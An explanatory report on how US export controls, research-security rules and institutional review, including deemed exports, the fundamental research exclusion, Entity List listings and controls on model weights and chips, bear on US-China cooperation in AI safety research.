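# Export controls, research security and international cooperation on AI safety research

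## What are these rules, and why would rivals cooperate on AI safety?

Export controls, research-security rules and institutional review limit what researchers may share with colleagues in other countries. Governments wrote most of these rules for technology in general, from machine tools to encryption software. They now also apply to research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control.

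Much AI research crosses borders, including between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from these two countries work together more than researchers from any other pair. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign author. These scientists work together while their governments compete for the lead in AI, and the rules apply to them whatever their reasons for cooperating.

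### Three layers of rules

Suppose a university group in California wants to build a safety test for AI models with a group in Beijing. The first layer of rules, export controls, limits what the two groups may share. These laws require a licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or person. The United States has two main sets. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and their technical data. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover some less sensitive military items, "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses, and purely commercial products.

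The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the EAR. Under its guidance, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and for what. The Californian group, for example, might be free to send a program to Toronto but need a licence to send the same program to Beijing. BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* defines "item" as "commodities, software, and technology", so a file or a technical explanation can need a licence just as a machine can. Gifts and donations count as well as sales, which matters to academics, who seldom sell anything. The sender has to work out whether a licence is needed, and the University of Pittsburgh's trade compliance office warns its researchers that classifying a product under the EAR is highly technical.

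Research security, the second layer, consists of rules and checks meant to stop a foreign state from stealing, misusing or steering research. In the United States, much of it goes back to a presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33. According to a fact sheet from the White House science office (OSTP, 2021), the memorandum is meant to protect intellectual capital, prevent the misappropriation of research and look after taxpayers' money, while keeping research open. It bars federal staff from talent recruitment programmes sponsored by foreign governments. Researchers who apply for federal money also have to make disclosures. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists the scope and frequency of those disclosures among the things Congress might still change. A project that involves no controlled item can still run into trouble under these rules because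 of who employs a partner or who funds the work.

Institutional review is the check that a university, company or funder makes before a project starts. Kansas State University's *Research Security and Integrity Working Group* is one example. The university set out to meet the 2021 memorandum with the help of 21 practices that a White House committee recommended. According to Bucknall and colleagues, such a review usually requires an academic to consider whether others could misuse the results, whether the partner has military links and what the politics of the partner's country are like. The academic may also have to compare names with sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of controlled items. Companies face further rules on investment. For instance, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review a foreign stake in an American firm for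 its effect on national security.

The third layer partly overlaps with the first two, because most researchers first encounter export law and funders' conditions through their university's compliance office. But an institution can also turn down a project that the law would allow.

### What counts as technical AI safety, and as cooperation

Technical AI safety is research in computer science, engineering or mathematics that aims to make AI systems safer or their governance workable. Universities, companies and government institutes all do this research. Three of its terms come up often in arguments about sharing research.

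*Model weights* are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with the file containing the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further, including in ways that remove its safeguards. Developers of "open-weight" models publish this file, while developers of "closed-weight" models keep it on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model. Some safety research needs the weights because it studies what happens inside the model.

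An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Many evaluations are harmless, such as counting how often a model states falsehoods. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Designing such a test may require knowledge that governments guard.

A *verification mechanism* is a technical method for checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as where a data centre is or how much computing power a training run used. Bucknall and colleagues use training data to illustrate how verification differs from evaluation. Finding out what data went into a model is evaluation, because the answer is unknown at the start. If a developer has already said that a particular dataset went into the model, confirming or refuting that statement is verification. Verification therefore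 need not reveal much new information, which makes it attractive to parties that distrust each other.

Scholars disagree on how "cooperation" differs from related terms. Bucknall and colleagues use *coordination* for parties that acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and *collaboration* for parties that pursue shared goals jointly. *Cooperation* covers both. Their example of coordination is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union affirmed common aims for AI without starting any joint work. Their example of collaboration is the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as both government bodies were then called, which jointly tested advanced models, including OpenAI's o1.

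Two governments can sign the same declaration without exchanging any code, but joint testing requires people to share methods, data and access to models. An export-control officer or a university lawyer may have to review each of those transfers.

Governments have so far collaborated on AI safety mostly with friendly countries. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), issued at the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed "coordination and collaboration" on the science of AI safety. China joined neither this statement nor the one made by ministers at the summit. However, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI also joined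 the separate pledges that companies made at Seoul.

### Why rivals cooperate on strategic technology

Scientists and companies often cooperate for reasons that have little to do with geopolitics. An academic wants to work with whoever knows the subject best, and a company wants its products to be compatible with those of its suppliers and customers. States need a stronger motive to help a rival, and Bucknall and colleagues draw several from the theory of international cooperation.

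A single state cannot control every risk on its own. Criminals who launder money through cryptocurrency can move it across borders in minutes, and the United States and China have agreed to fight the practice together despite their rivalry. An AI system built in one country and misused in another would present a similar problem. To assess whether the two governments see the same dangers, Siddiqui and colleagues read 44 policy and corporate documents from both countries in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This overlap is encouraging, but it is evidence only of what officials and companies write. The team also finished its analysis before the second Trump administration rescinded the executive order on AI that supplied much of the American material.

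Rivals also cooperate to share costs. Russia and the United States built the International Space Station with other partners because each had skills and hardware the others could use. Several rival powers are also sharing the cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, though it is nine years behind schedule and private fusion companies may overtake it. Cost seems a weaker reason to cooperate on AI safety because most safety research needs no machine on that scale, though experiments on the largest models can require more computing power than a university can afford.

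Fear of accidents and escalation is the motive with the most historical precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory, with sensors of an agreed resolution, so that each could see that the others were not preparing an attack. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty, which shows that such arrangements can lapse when relations worsen.

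The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the case that most resembles technical work on AI safety. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons (Shaner, *The Joint Verification Experiments as a Global Non-Proliferation Exercise*). More than a decade later, neither had ratified it because they could not agree on how to check the size of a blast.

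The two sides disagreed about how to measure the size of a nuclear explosion. The American side wanted to use a system called CORRTEX, which required an electrical cable within 10 or 15 yards of the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing gives the size of the blast. The Soviet side preferred to measure the earth's tremors from many miles away, as seismologists do with earthquakes. The Americans considered this less accurate, but it did not bring foreign technicians and their equipment close to a nuclear device, as CORRTEX did.

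Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories came to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the online archive *Lab-to-Lab*. The two sides then agreed that each would explode a device at its own test site and that both would measure both explosions. According to a 1988 White House statement in the Reagan Library, the United States hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept the routine use of CORRTEX.

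The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room with Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos. Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* describes Hecker's anxiety that the bomb might fizzle in front of them and damage the credibility of the American deterrent. A rival could have learned something about the weapons even from an exercise in measurement. The second explosion followed at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and the White House announced, in another statement in the Reagan Library (1988), that the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive. Ratification came in 1990.

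Several participants thought the human contact mattered more than the data. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, also on the Soviet side, recalled that trust grew step by step and made later joint projects possible.

These recollections come from people who were glad they took part, and the case has limits as a model for AI. *Lab-to-Lab* calls the experiment a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, so it is better evidence that scientists can make use of good relations than that they can create them. The scientists were also there at the request of both governments, whereas a university group with a partner in Beijing has no such mandate and must get past each layer of rules by itself. The choice of subject probably does carry over to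 AI. The two sides found something narrow that each wanted to know and that they could study without exchanging their bomb designs.

### The fear of leaked advantage

However, cooperation could hand a rival the advantage that export controls exist to protect. A country in the lead has more to lose from an open exchange than one that is catching up. The history of AI offers evidence for both sides of the argument. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper AI models practical to train. Developers everywhere, including American ones, gained from it. But Bucknall and colleagues also note that American joint ventures in China gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost, and the first head of Microsoft's laboratory went on to found a leading Chinese AI company.

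The worry has grown as the models have improved. In September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report the charge and China's reply that it was "groundless". They also quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who wrote that month that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two governments agreed later that month on a channel for AI-related incidents. But according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, negotiators had kept chip export controls out of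 the talks.

The distillation dispute is weaker evidence against joint safety research than it may look. If the accusation is true, the firms got what they wanted from the output of American models, without a joint project. Information also flows both ways. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that safety talks give Washington a valuable view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. The worry still has some basis. Sharing closed model weights would give away far more than sharing a method for checking where a data centre is, and some safety methods also make models more capable, which is one of four risks that Bucknall and colleagues single out.

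Much therefore depends on what the partners share, but the general checks are poor at telling one kind of safety research from another. A compliance officer who follows them will establish what the item is, where it is going, who the partner works for and who is paying. The officer may never have reason to ask whether a method would make a model more powerful or only easier to inspect, or what danger might grow if the project did not happen. Bucknall and colleagues call this a conceptual gap, because few existing tools address the specific features of a particular technology. They base their account of the checks on conversations with experts rather than a full survey of the rules, and they take no position on whether the present measures are sufficient. Whether checks built for technology in general suit research meant to make AI safer is still an open question.

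## When does sharing research with a foreign colleague count as an export?

Under US law, sharing research with a foreign colleague can count as an export even when both people are in the United States. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, warns its staff that exports can include demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits for foreign colleagues in the country, as well as shipments abroad. To decide whether an export needs a licence, a compliance officer works through a series of questions in order. Most university research on AI safety can probably be cleared at the first question, but much of the research inside AI companies cannot.

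### The order of the questions

The officer first checks whether the law applies. According to BIS's *§ 734.1 Introduction*, people have no obligations under the EAR if their item and activity both fall outside its scope. The officer looks at the ITAR before the EAR, as Berkeley Lab's *Steps and Considerations for Review of Transactions and Activities with Entities* recommends, because the State Department controls everything on the US Munitions List. Under the ITAR, disclosing technical data to a foreigner is an export, and so is teaching a foreigner to design a military item. Nearly all such exports need a licence, and the State Department's general policy is to refuse one for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Ordinary AI safety research seldom comes close to anything on the Munitions List, although a test of what a model knows about weapons might.

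The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items in the United States, items of American origin abroad, and some foreign products that contain American parts or technology. A program that a professor writes in California is therefore subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies.

If the item is subject to the EAR, the officer classifies it using the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes goods, software or technology, and gives the reasons for controlling them and the countries to which those reasons apply. "Technology" here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Anything subject to the EAR that no entry describes is classified as EAR99. A program that counts how often a chatbot states falsehoods would most likely be EAR99.

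The officer next checks the destination, the recipient and the use. An EAR99 item can go to most countries without a licence, unless the destination is under an embargo, the recipient is on certain restricted lists, or the sender knows that the item will help a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. Finally, the officer checks whether a licence exception applies. An exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter who meets its conditions send the item without applying for a licence. If no exception applies, the exporter must obtain any required licence before sending the item.

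### A doctoral student in California

Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, even in conversation, legally counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a *deemed export*.

Suppose a Chinese citizen is writing a doctoral thesis in California on how to detect tampering with AI chips. She developed the method herself and will publish it, so her supervisor can discuss it with her freely. A chip company then lends the group unpublished documents on how it makes a chip, and sending that technology to China would require a licence. The university needs a licence before the supervisor shows her the documents, because showing them to her counts as exporting them to China.

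According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013 but are still on its website, a university needs such a licence if it intends to release controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a licence. Foreign nationals include students, tourists, visiting scholars and diplomats, but not US citizens, permanent residents or people with refugee or asylum status. The student would therefore stop counting as a foreign national on the day she received a green card.

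It would also change if she had become a permanent resident of Britain before moving to California, because BIS normally goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The ITAR are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release of military data counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. A release to her would therefore still count as an export to China.

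BIS explains the rule by saying that there is "no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side in a laboratory. That seems right, but the rule has limits. It does not regulate hiring, and BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) make clear that it does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. The student could therefore run the company's compiled testing tool in the laboratory but might need a licence to read its source code.

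### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions take most academic work outside the export regulations. The first, in 15 CFR 734.7, covers published information. Unclassified technology or software is not subject to the regulations once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes material published in journals, held in open libraries, presented at open conferences or posted on public websites.

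A manuscript can qualify as published before it appears, if the author submits it intending to make it public. In the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, this covers drafts sent to "domestic or foreign co-authors, editors, or reviewers", as well as to researchers conducting fundamental research. A professor in California can thus email a draft paper, with its dataset and algorithms, to a co-author in Beijing. However, some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication.

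Export controls may apply when a former student sends a colleague overseas a copy of a thesis on controlled technology. According to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), this may depend on where in the institution the thesis is kept. A thesis that is not readily available in the university library is not considered published, though it may still fall outside the controls if it came from fundamental research.

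Under that second exclusion, 15 CFR 734.8, technology or software that arises during, or results from, fundamental research is outside the EAR if it is "intended to be published". Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that researchers normally publish and share widely with others in their field. They must also have agreed to no limits on it "for proprietary or national security reasons". BIS interprets the exclusion to cover research that its authors intend to publish, even if no journal accepts it.

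A sponsor may check a draft for confidential information it supplied, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. But a project loses the exclusion if the sponsor can veto publication. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns that a private confidentiality agreement between a professor and a sponsor has the same effect, even if it is not in the university's contract.

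The ITAR have a narrower version of the EAR exclusion. Oklahoma State University tells its researchers that university work loses the ITAR exclusion if they accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the research and limits access to it. It also covers only research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company that published everything could use the EAR exclusion but not the ITAR one.

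### What the exclusions leave out

The fundamental research exclusion applies to a project's results. Material supplied to the project stays under the ordinary rules, which is why the exclusion covers the student's thesis but not the chip company's documents. BIS guidance on research with biological items gives a similar example, in which a company sends a university proprietary technology on condition that nobody publishes it. An AI safety group that studies a company's model may be in the same position, able to share its findings with a partner abroad but perhaps not the unpublished source code the company supplied for the study.

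Physical goods are also outside the exclusion. The student could publish the design of a tamper detector, but sending a prototype, or the chip it protects, to Beijing would be an ordinary export. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reports that in ten years at least nine universities disclosed to BIS possibly illegal exports to organisations on the Entity List, including some of genetic material. That is a small number for so large a sector, but it includes only cases that universities noticed and chose to disclose.

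Research can also lose the exclusion partway through. Once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, those results become subject to the EAR if they are otherwise within its scope. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, warns its members about the point at which open inquiry turns into proprietary development or commercialisation. If the restrictions expire or the parties remove them, the results qualify for the exclusion again.

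### Where AI safety research falls

Whether AI safety research is controlled depends on publication and has little to do with how dangerous the work is. A university paper on why models deceive their users can usually be shared with anyone, along with its code and data. A company's unpublished method for catching such deception is subject to the EAR because the company keeps it secret for commercial reasons.

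Companies can do fundamental research too, and the EAR treats a corporate team that is free to publish the same way as a university group. But corporate researchers often need their employer's approval before publishing. The reviews that section 734.8 expressly allows concern patents, a sponsor's confidential information and the systems of government laboratories, so a cautious company lawyer could reasonably treat a draft as subject to the EAR until the company clears it for release.

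An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Many safety tools would presumably be EAR99 and could go to an ordinary Chinese university without a licence. For these tools, the partner's identity usually matters more than the technology. Model weights are a separate matter, since BIS has at times tried to control them directly.

Because the rules put so much weight on publication, the more careful course of warning a foreign developer privately about a safety flaw may carry more legal risk than publishing it. Suppose a researcher finds a reliable way to strip the safeguards from a widely used model. If she posts the method on the internet, the EAR no longer apply to it. If she withholds it from the public and tells only a foreign developer, she is sharing restricted information and has to work through all the questions above. She might argue that she withheld it for public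 safety, and so accepted no restriction for "proprietary or national security reasons". Under BIS's guidance on listed universities, however, research is not fundamental when a laboratory or researcher restricts publication of the outcome or the methods, and there is no exception for good motives.

### What an Entity List entry forbids

The Entity List names foreign organisations and people to whom exports need a special licence. BIS first published it in 1997 to keep goods from programmes building weapons of mass destruction. The grounds have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, controls the list. It adds a name by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote.

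A listing imposes a licence requirement for items subject to the EAR, though people often describe it as a ban. Many entries cover every such item, including EAR99 items, and BIS most commonly reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. Licence exceptions are almost never available. Anything not subject to the EAR remains so, whoever receives it. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) confirm that an American company may do joint research with a listed university if the work remains fundamental research. Their answers on other dealings are less uniform.

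| Dealing with a listed university | BIS's position |
|---|---|
| Publishing the results of joint fundamental research | No licence for the results, though inputs may need one |
| Sharing unpublished technology with one of its professors | May need a licence, as if the university itself received it |
| Taking on one of its students as an intern | The listing does not extend to students, but it is a warning sign, and the deemed-export rules still apply |
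| Hiring one of its former employees | Lawful, after extra checks |
| Buying something from it | The listing does not forbid it, though other sanctions may |
| Donating equipment to it | Depends on the equipment and on the terms of the entry |

BIS treats students differently from staff because students don't owe the university the kind of duty that an employee or trustee does. An organisation's listing also applies to its staff, even when they are on leave. One of the older deemed-export answers concerns an Indian on sabbatical from a listed organisation who wants to join an American firm's training programme. The firm needs a licence to discuss its proprietary technology with the visitor, even though the same technology could be sent to India without one. The same problem would probably arise with a Chinese professor whose main post is at an unlisted university but who has a second post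 at a listed institute.

### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy

In 2025 BIS added two Chinese organisations involved in international AI safety discussions to its Entity List. One was Zhipu AI, added on 16 January with nine related firms, eight months after it joined the companies' safety pledges at Seoul. The Federal Register notice (2025) gives a one-sentence reason: the firms advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". Exporters now need a licence to supply these firms with any item subject to the EAR, and BIS refuses applications by default.

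The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, followed Zhipu onto the Entity List on 25 March. BIS alleges in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that the academy acquired, and tried to acquire, American items to support military modernisation, and that it developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The academy is subject to the same terms as Zhipu, plus a "footnote 4" designation that extends the licence requirement to some goods made outside the United States.

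Both organisations responded by pointing to their conduct on safety. Zhipu said that it had always developed AI to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reported for the state-owned China Daily that the academy said its research was open to the public and that it had actively participated in international dialogues on AI safety. These replies do not settle the accusation, because BIS published its conclusions without the evidence behind them, and an institute can do serious safety research while also working for the military. The legal test also does not require BIS to weigh the value of an organisation's safety work before listing it.

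MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would hurt cooperation, which is probably correct for companies. An American professor may still write an open paper with the academy's staff, but an American company needs a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished safety test, even an EAR99 test that it could send to an unlisted firm nearby without one. Zhipu and an American company that made the same pledges at Seoul can therefore freely compare published methods, but not confidential details of how each is keeping those pledges.

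BIS can also encourage joint research by removing organisations from the list. The notice that added Zhipu removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, to reduce barriers to energy cooperation and joint research with India. The interim rule *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* makes a narrower concession, which lets people working on technical standards release specified software and technology to any listed entity without a licence. A group drafting a standard for AI safety tests might benefit from this, but a private research partnership would not.

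### Subsidiaries and the suspended Affiliates Rule

A listing does not automatically cover companies that the listed organisation owns. It covers the organisation's branches, but BIS treats a legally distinct subsidiary as separate unless the subsidiary acts as a front. BIS therefore had to name ten Zhipu companies individually. In March 2025 it likewise added six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese cloud-computing group it had listed two years before.

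The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, closed this gap for six weeks. According to BIS (2025), the rule automatically applies the restrictions to any entity at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations, directly or indirectly, alone or together. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea. The National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) presents the suspension as part of a trade bargain with China.

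The rule is still suspended in December 2026, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. China's Ministry of Commerce extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). If the rule returns, an American company will have to trace a Chinese partner's owners, through chains of shareholders if necessary, before it shares unpublished work. A team planning a project for 2027 cannot yet know whether it will have to do this.

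### Is the exclusion narrowing in practice?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) argues that the protection offered by the fundamental research exclusion may be narrowing, even though its wording has not changed since 2016. The article traces the principle behind the exclusion to NSDD-189, a 1985 Reagan administration directive under which the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control of federally funded university research, the government was to classify it. According to the article, officials still affirm this principle but are changing the conditions on which they accept openness.

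Several US research security measures concern money and disclosure. The National Science Foundation has restricted awards to people and institutions with ties to what the government calls malign foreign talent programmes. The Education Department opened a new portal in 2026 for reporting foreign gifts and contracts, and the Pentagon announced stronger security for the fundamental research it supports. Mayer Brown describes letters that two congressional committee chairmen sent to NASA and the FBI in February 2026 about a Stanford professor. About 58 of the professor's co-authored papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and 31 of those were written with a Chinese centre now on the Entity List. The letter to the FBI included these papers, although joint papers can be lawful under section 734.8.

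Mayer Brown's lawyers are right about the direction of policy, but the case for a narrower exclusion is weaker than the number of examples suggests. None of these measures makes an openly published paper subject to the EAR, and some of the toughest were only proposals. A bill to deny federal money for fundamental research with many Chinese universities was still a draft when they wrote. The final defence act omitted an amendment that would have made universities track certain researchers after they changed jobs. The firm also sells advice on these rules, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

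Congress has restricted even openly publishable research because of who the partner is, though it did so by withholding money rather than requiring a licence. The Association of American Universities reports that the 2025 defence authorisation act prohibited Pentagon funding for fundamental research with institutions on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of problematic foreign entities. The 2026 act extended the restrictions.

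Funding terms can still make research subject to export controls. If a federal grant lets an agency block publication or keeps non-citizens off the project, the results do not qualify for the exclusion until the researchers have met those conditions and are free to publish. Training requirements, disclosure forms and general contract reminders that export laws exist do not have this effect. Most of the new conditions that Mayer Brown describes are of this milder kind. A university lawyer can check whether the exclusion is shrinking by looking for clauses on publication and participation.

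Institutions narrow the exclusion further by choice. Berkeley Lab generally declines activities with listed entities, and its divisional leaders must approve any exception, even where the export review has found nothing to prohibit. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* is stricter than BIS, advising staff that the exclusion does not cover any research collaboration with listed parties. A researcher who followed that advice would turn down an open paper with the Beijing Academy that BIS would allow without a licence.

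## Do export controls cover AI models, their weights and computing power?

US export controls cover advanced AI chips in detail and, since November 2026, some remote use of those chips. The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for model weights, though it nominally had one for almost two years. BIS can still restrict a particular model at very short notice, as it did in June 2026. These controls have little effect on safety projects that use only published work, but they matter to researchers who need a closed model's weights or a large cluster of chips.

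### The AI Diffusion rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS made the only detailed American attempt to control weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, set worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS reasoned that a rival might copy or reverse-engineer a model's design, but would need thousands of advanced chips to train weights of its own. A stolen copy of the weights, by contrast, could spread anywhere in the world at once.

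The new control list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (individual calculations). BIS used computing power as a stand-in for capability and accepted that better measures might appear. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing data did not.

Sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS planned to refuse most applications, except those for 18 close partners of the United States, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of these places could use a licence exception if they stored the weights securely. The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

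BIS exempted open-weight models, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because small independent groups use them to study safety. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved. Foreigners could still have used closed models through websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which connect a customer's software to the model, so a tester in Beijing could have queried a model without access to its weights.

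BIS waived the licence requirement for deemed exports to people employed by organisations headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese engineer employed by an American company could therefore have worked with its weights without a licence. The waiver would not have covered a visiting Chinese academic who was not on the payroll, a common arrangement in joint research.

### How much fine-tuning was allowed

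A group that fine-tuned an open-weight model and kept the result private would have had a closed model, so BIS allowed some extra training. According to its explanation of the rule, the limit was 2 × 10²⁵ operations or, if higher, 25 per cent of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one.

Suppose the reference figure was 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the best open-weight model had taken that many to train. A quarter of this is 4 × 10²⁵, which is more than the fixed allowance and so becomes the limit. A Californian group that added 3 × 10²⁵ operations to the open model could have sent the unpublished result to Beijing without a licence under 4E091. If it had added 5 × 10²⁵, it would have exceeded the limit, and the total of 2.1 × 10²⁶ would have been above both the 10²⁶ threshold and the reference figure. The group would then have needed a licence and would probably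 not have got one.

Safety researchers rarely work on this scale. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on a billion tokens thus takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the fixed allowance. However, the allowance applied only to open-weight models. A lightly modified copy of a closed model above the threshold was still above it, so a safety team would have needed a licence to send the copy abroad.

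### What happened after May 2025

None of this took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists three documents that BIS issued with the announcement, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models.

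BIS formally rescinded the rule 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that it had "never been enforced". The document uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" because an executive order changed the official term. The new rule also deleted entry 4E091 but kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

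Weights that a company keeps to itself are still subject to the EAR after the entry's deletion, probably as EAR99 items unless another entry describes them. The usual limits on EAR99 items would then apply, including the fairly strict one on weapons programmes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that "knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness of a high probability of it, and that an exporter can't escape the rule by avoiding the facts.

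The controls on chips are much tighter. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, or to a company headquartered there, wherever the chips are going. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this somewhat in January, when BIS began to consider some applications for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the change applied only to chips below certain performance limits that were already on sale in the United States, and exporters had to supply extensive certifications. In November BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on.

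### Renting computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports on this loophole and on Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

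The November rule narrows this gap by controlling the chips that go into data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a set of chips can do. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

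Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The owner also needs a licence if Chinese customers begin using more than the limit after the chips have arrived. Owners whose data centres already served such customers have 90 days to obtain one. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see online, because it did not think they posed the same threat to national security.

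### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 BIS restricted two models without using a control-list entry for model weights. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its more restricted model Mythos 5 with added safeguards for public use. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model and gave it 90 minutes to comply. The firm calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. The German broadcaster DW adds that it included Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the Diffusion rule would not have restricted.

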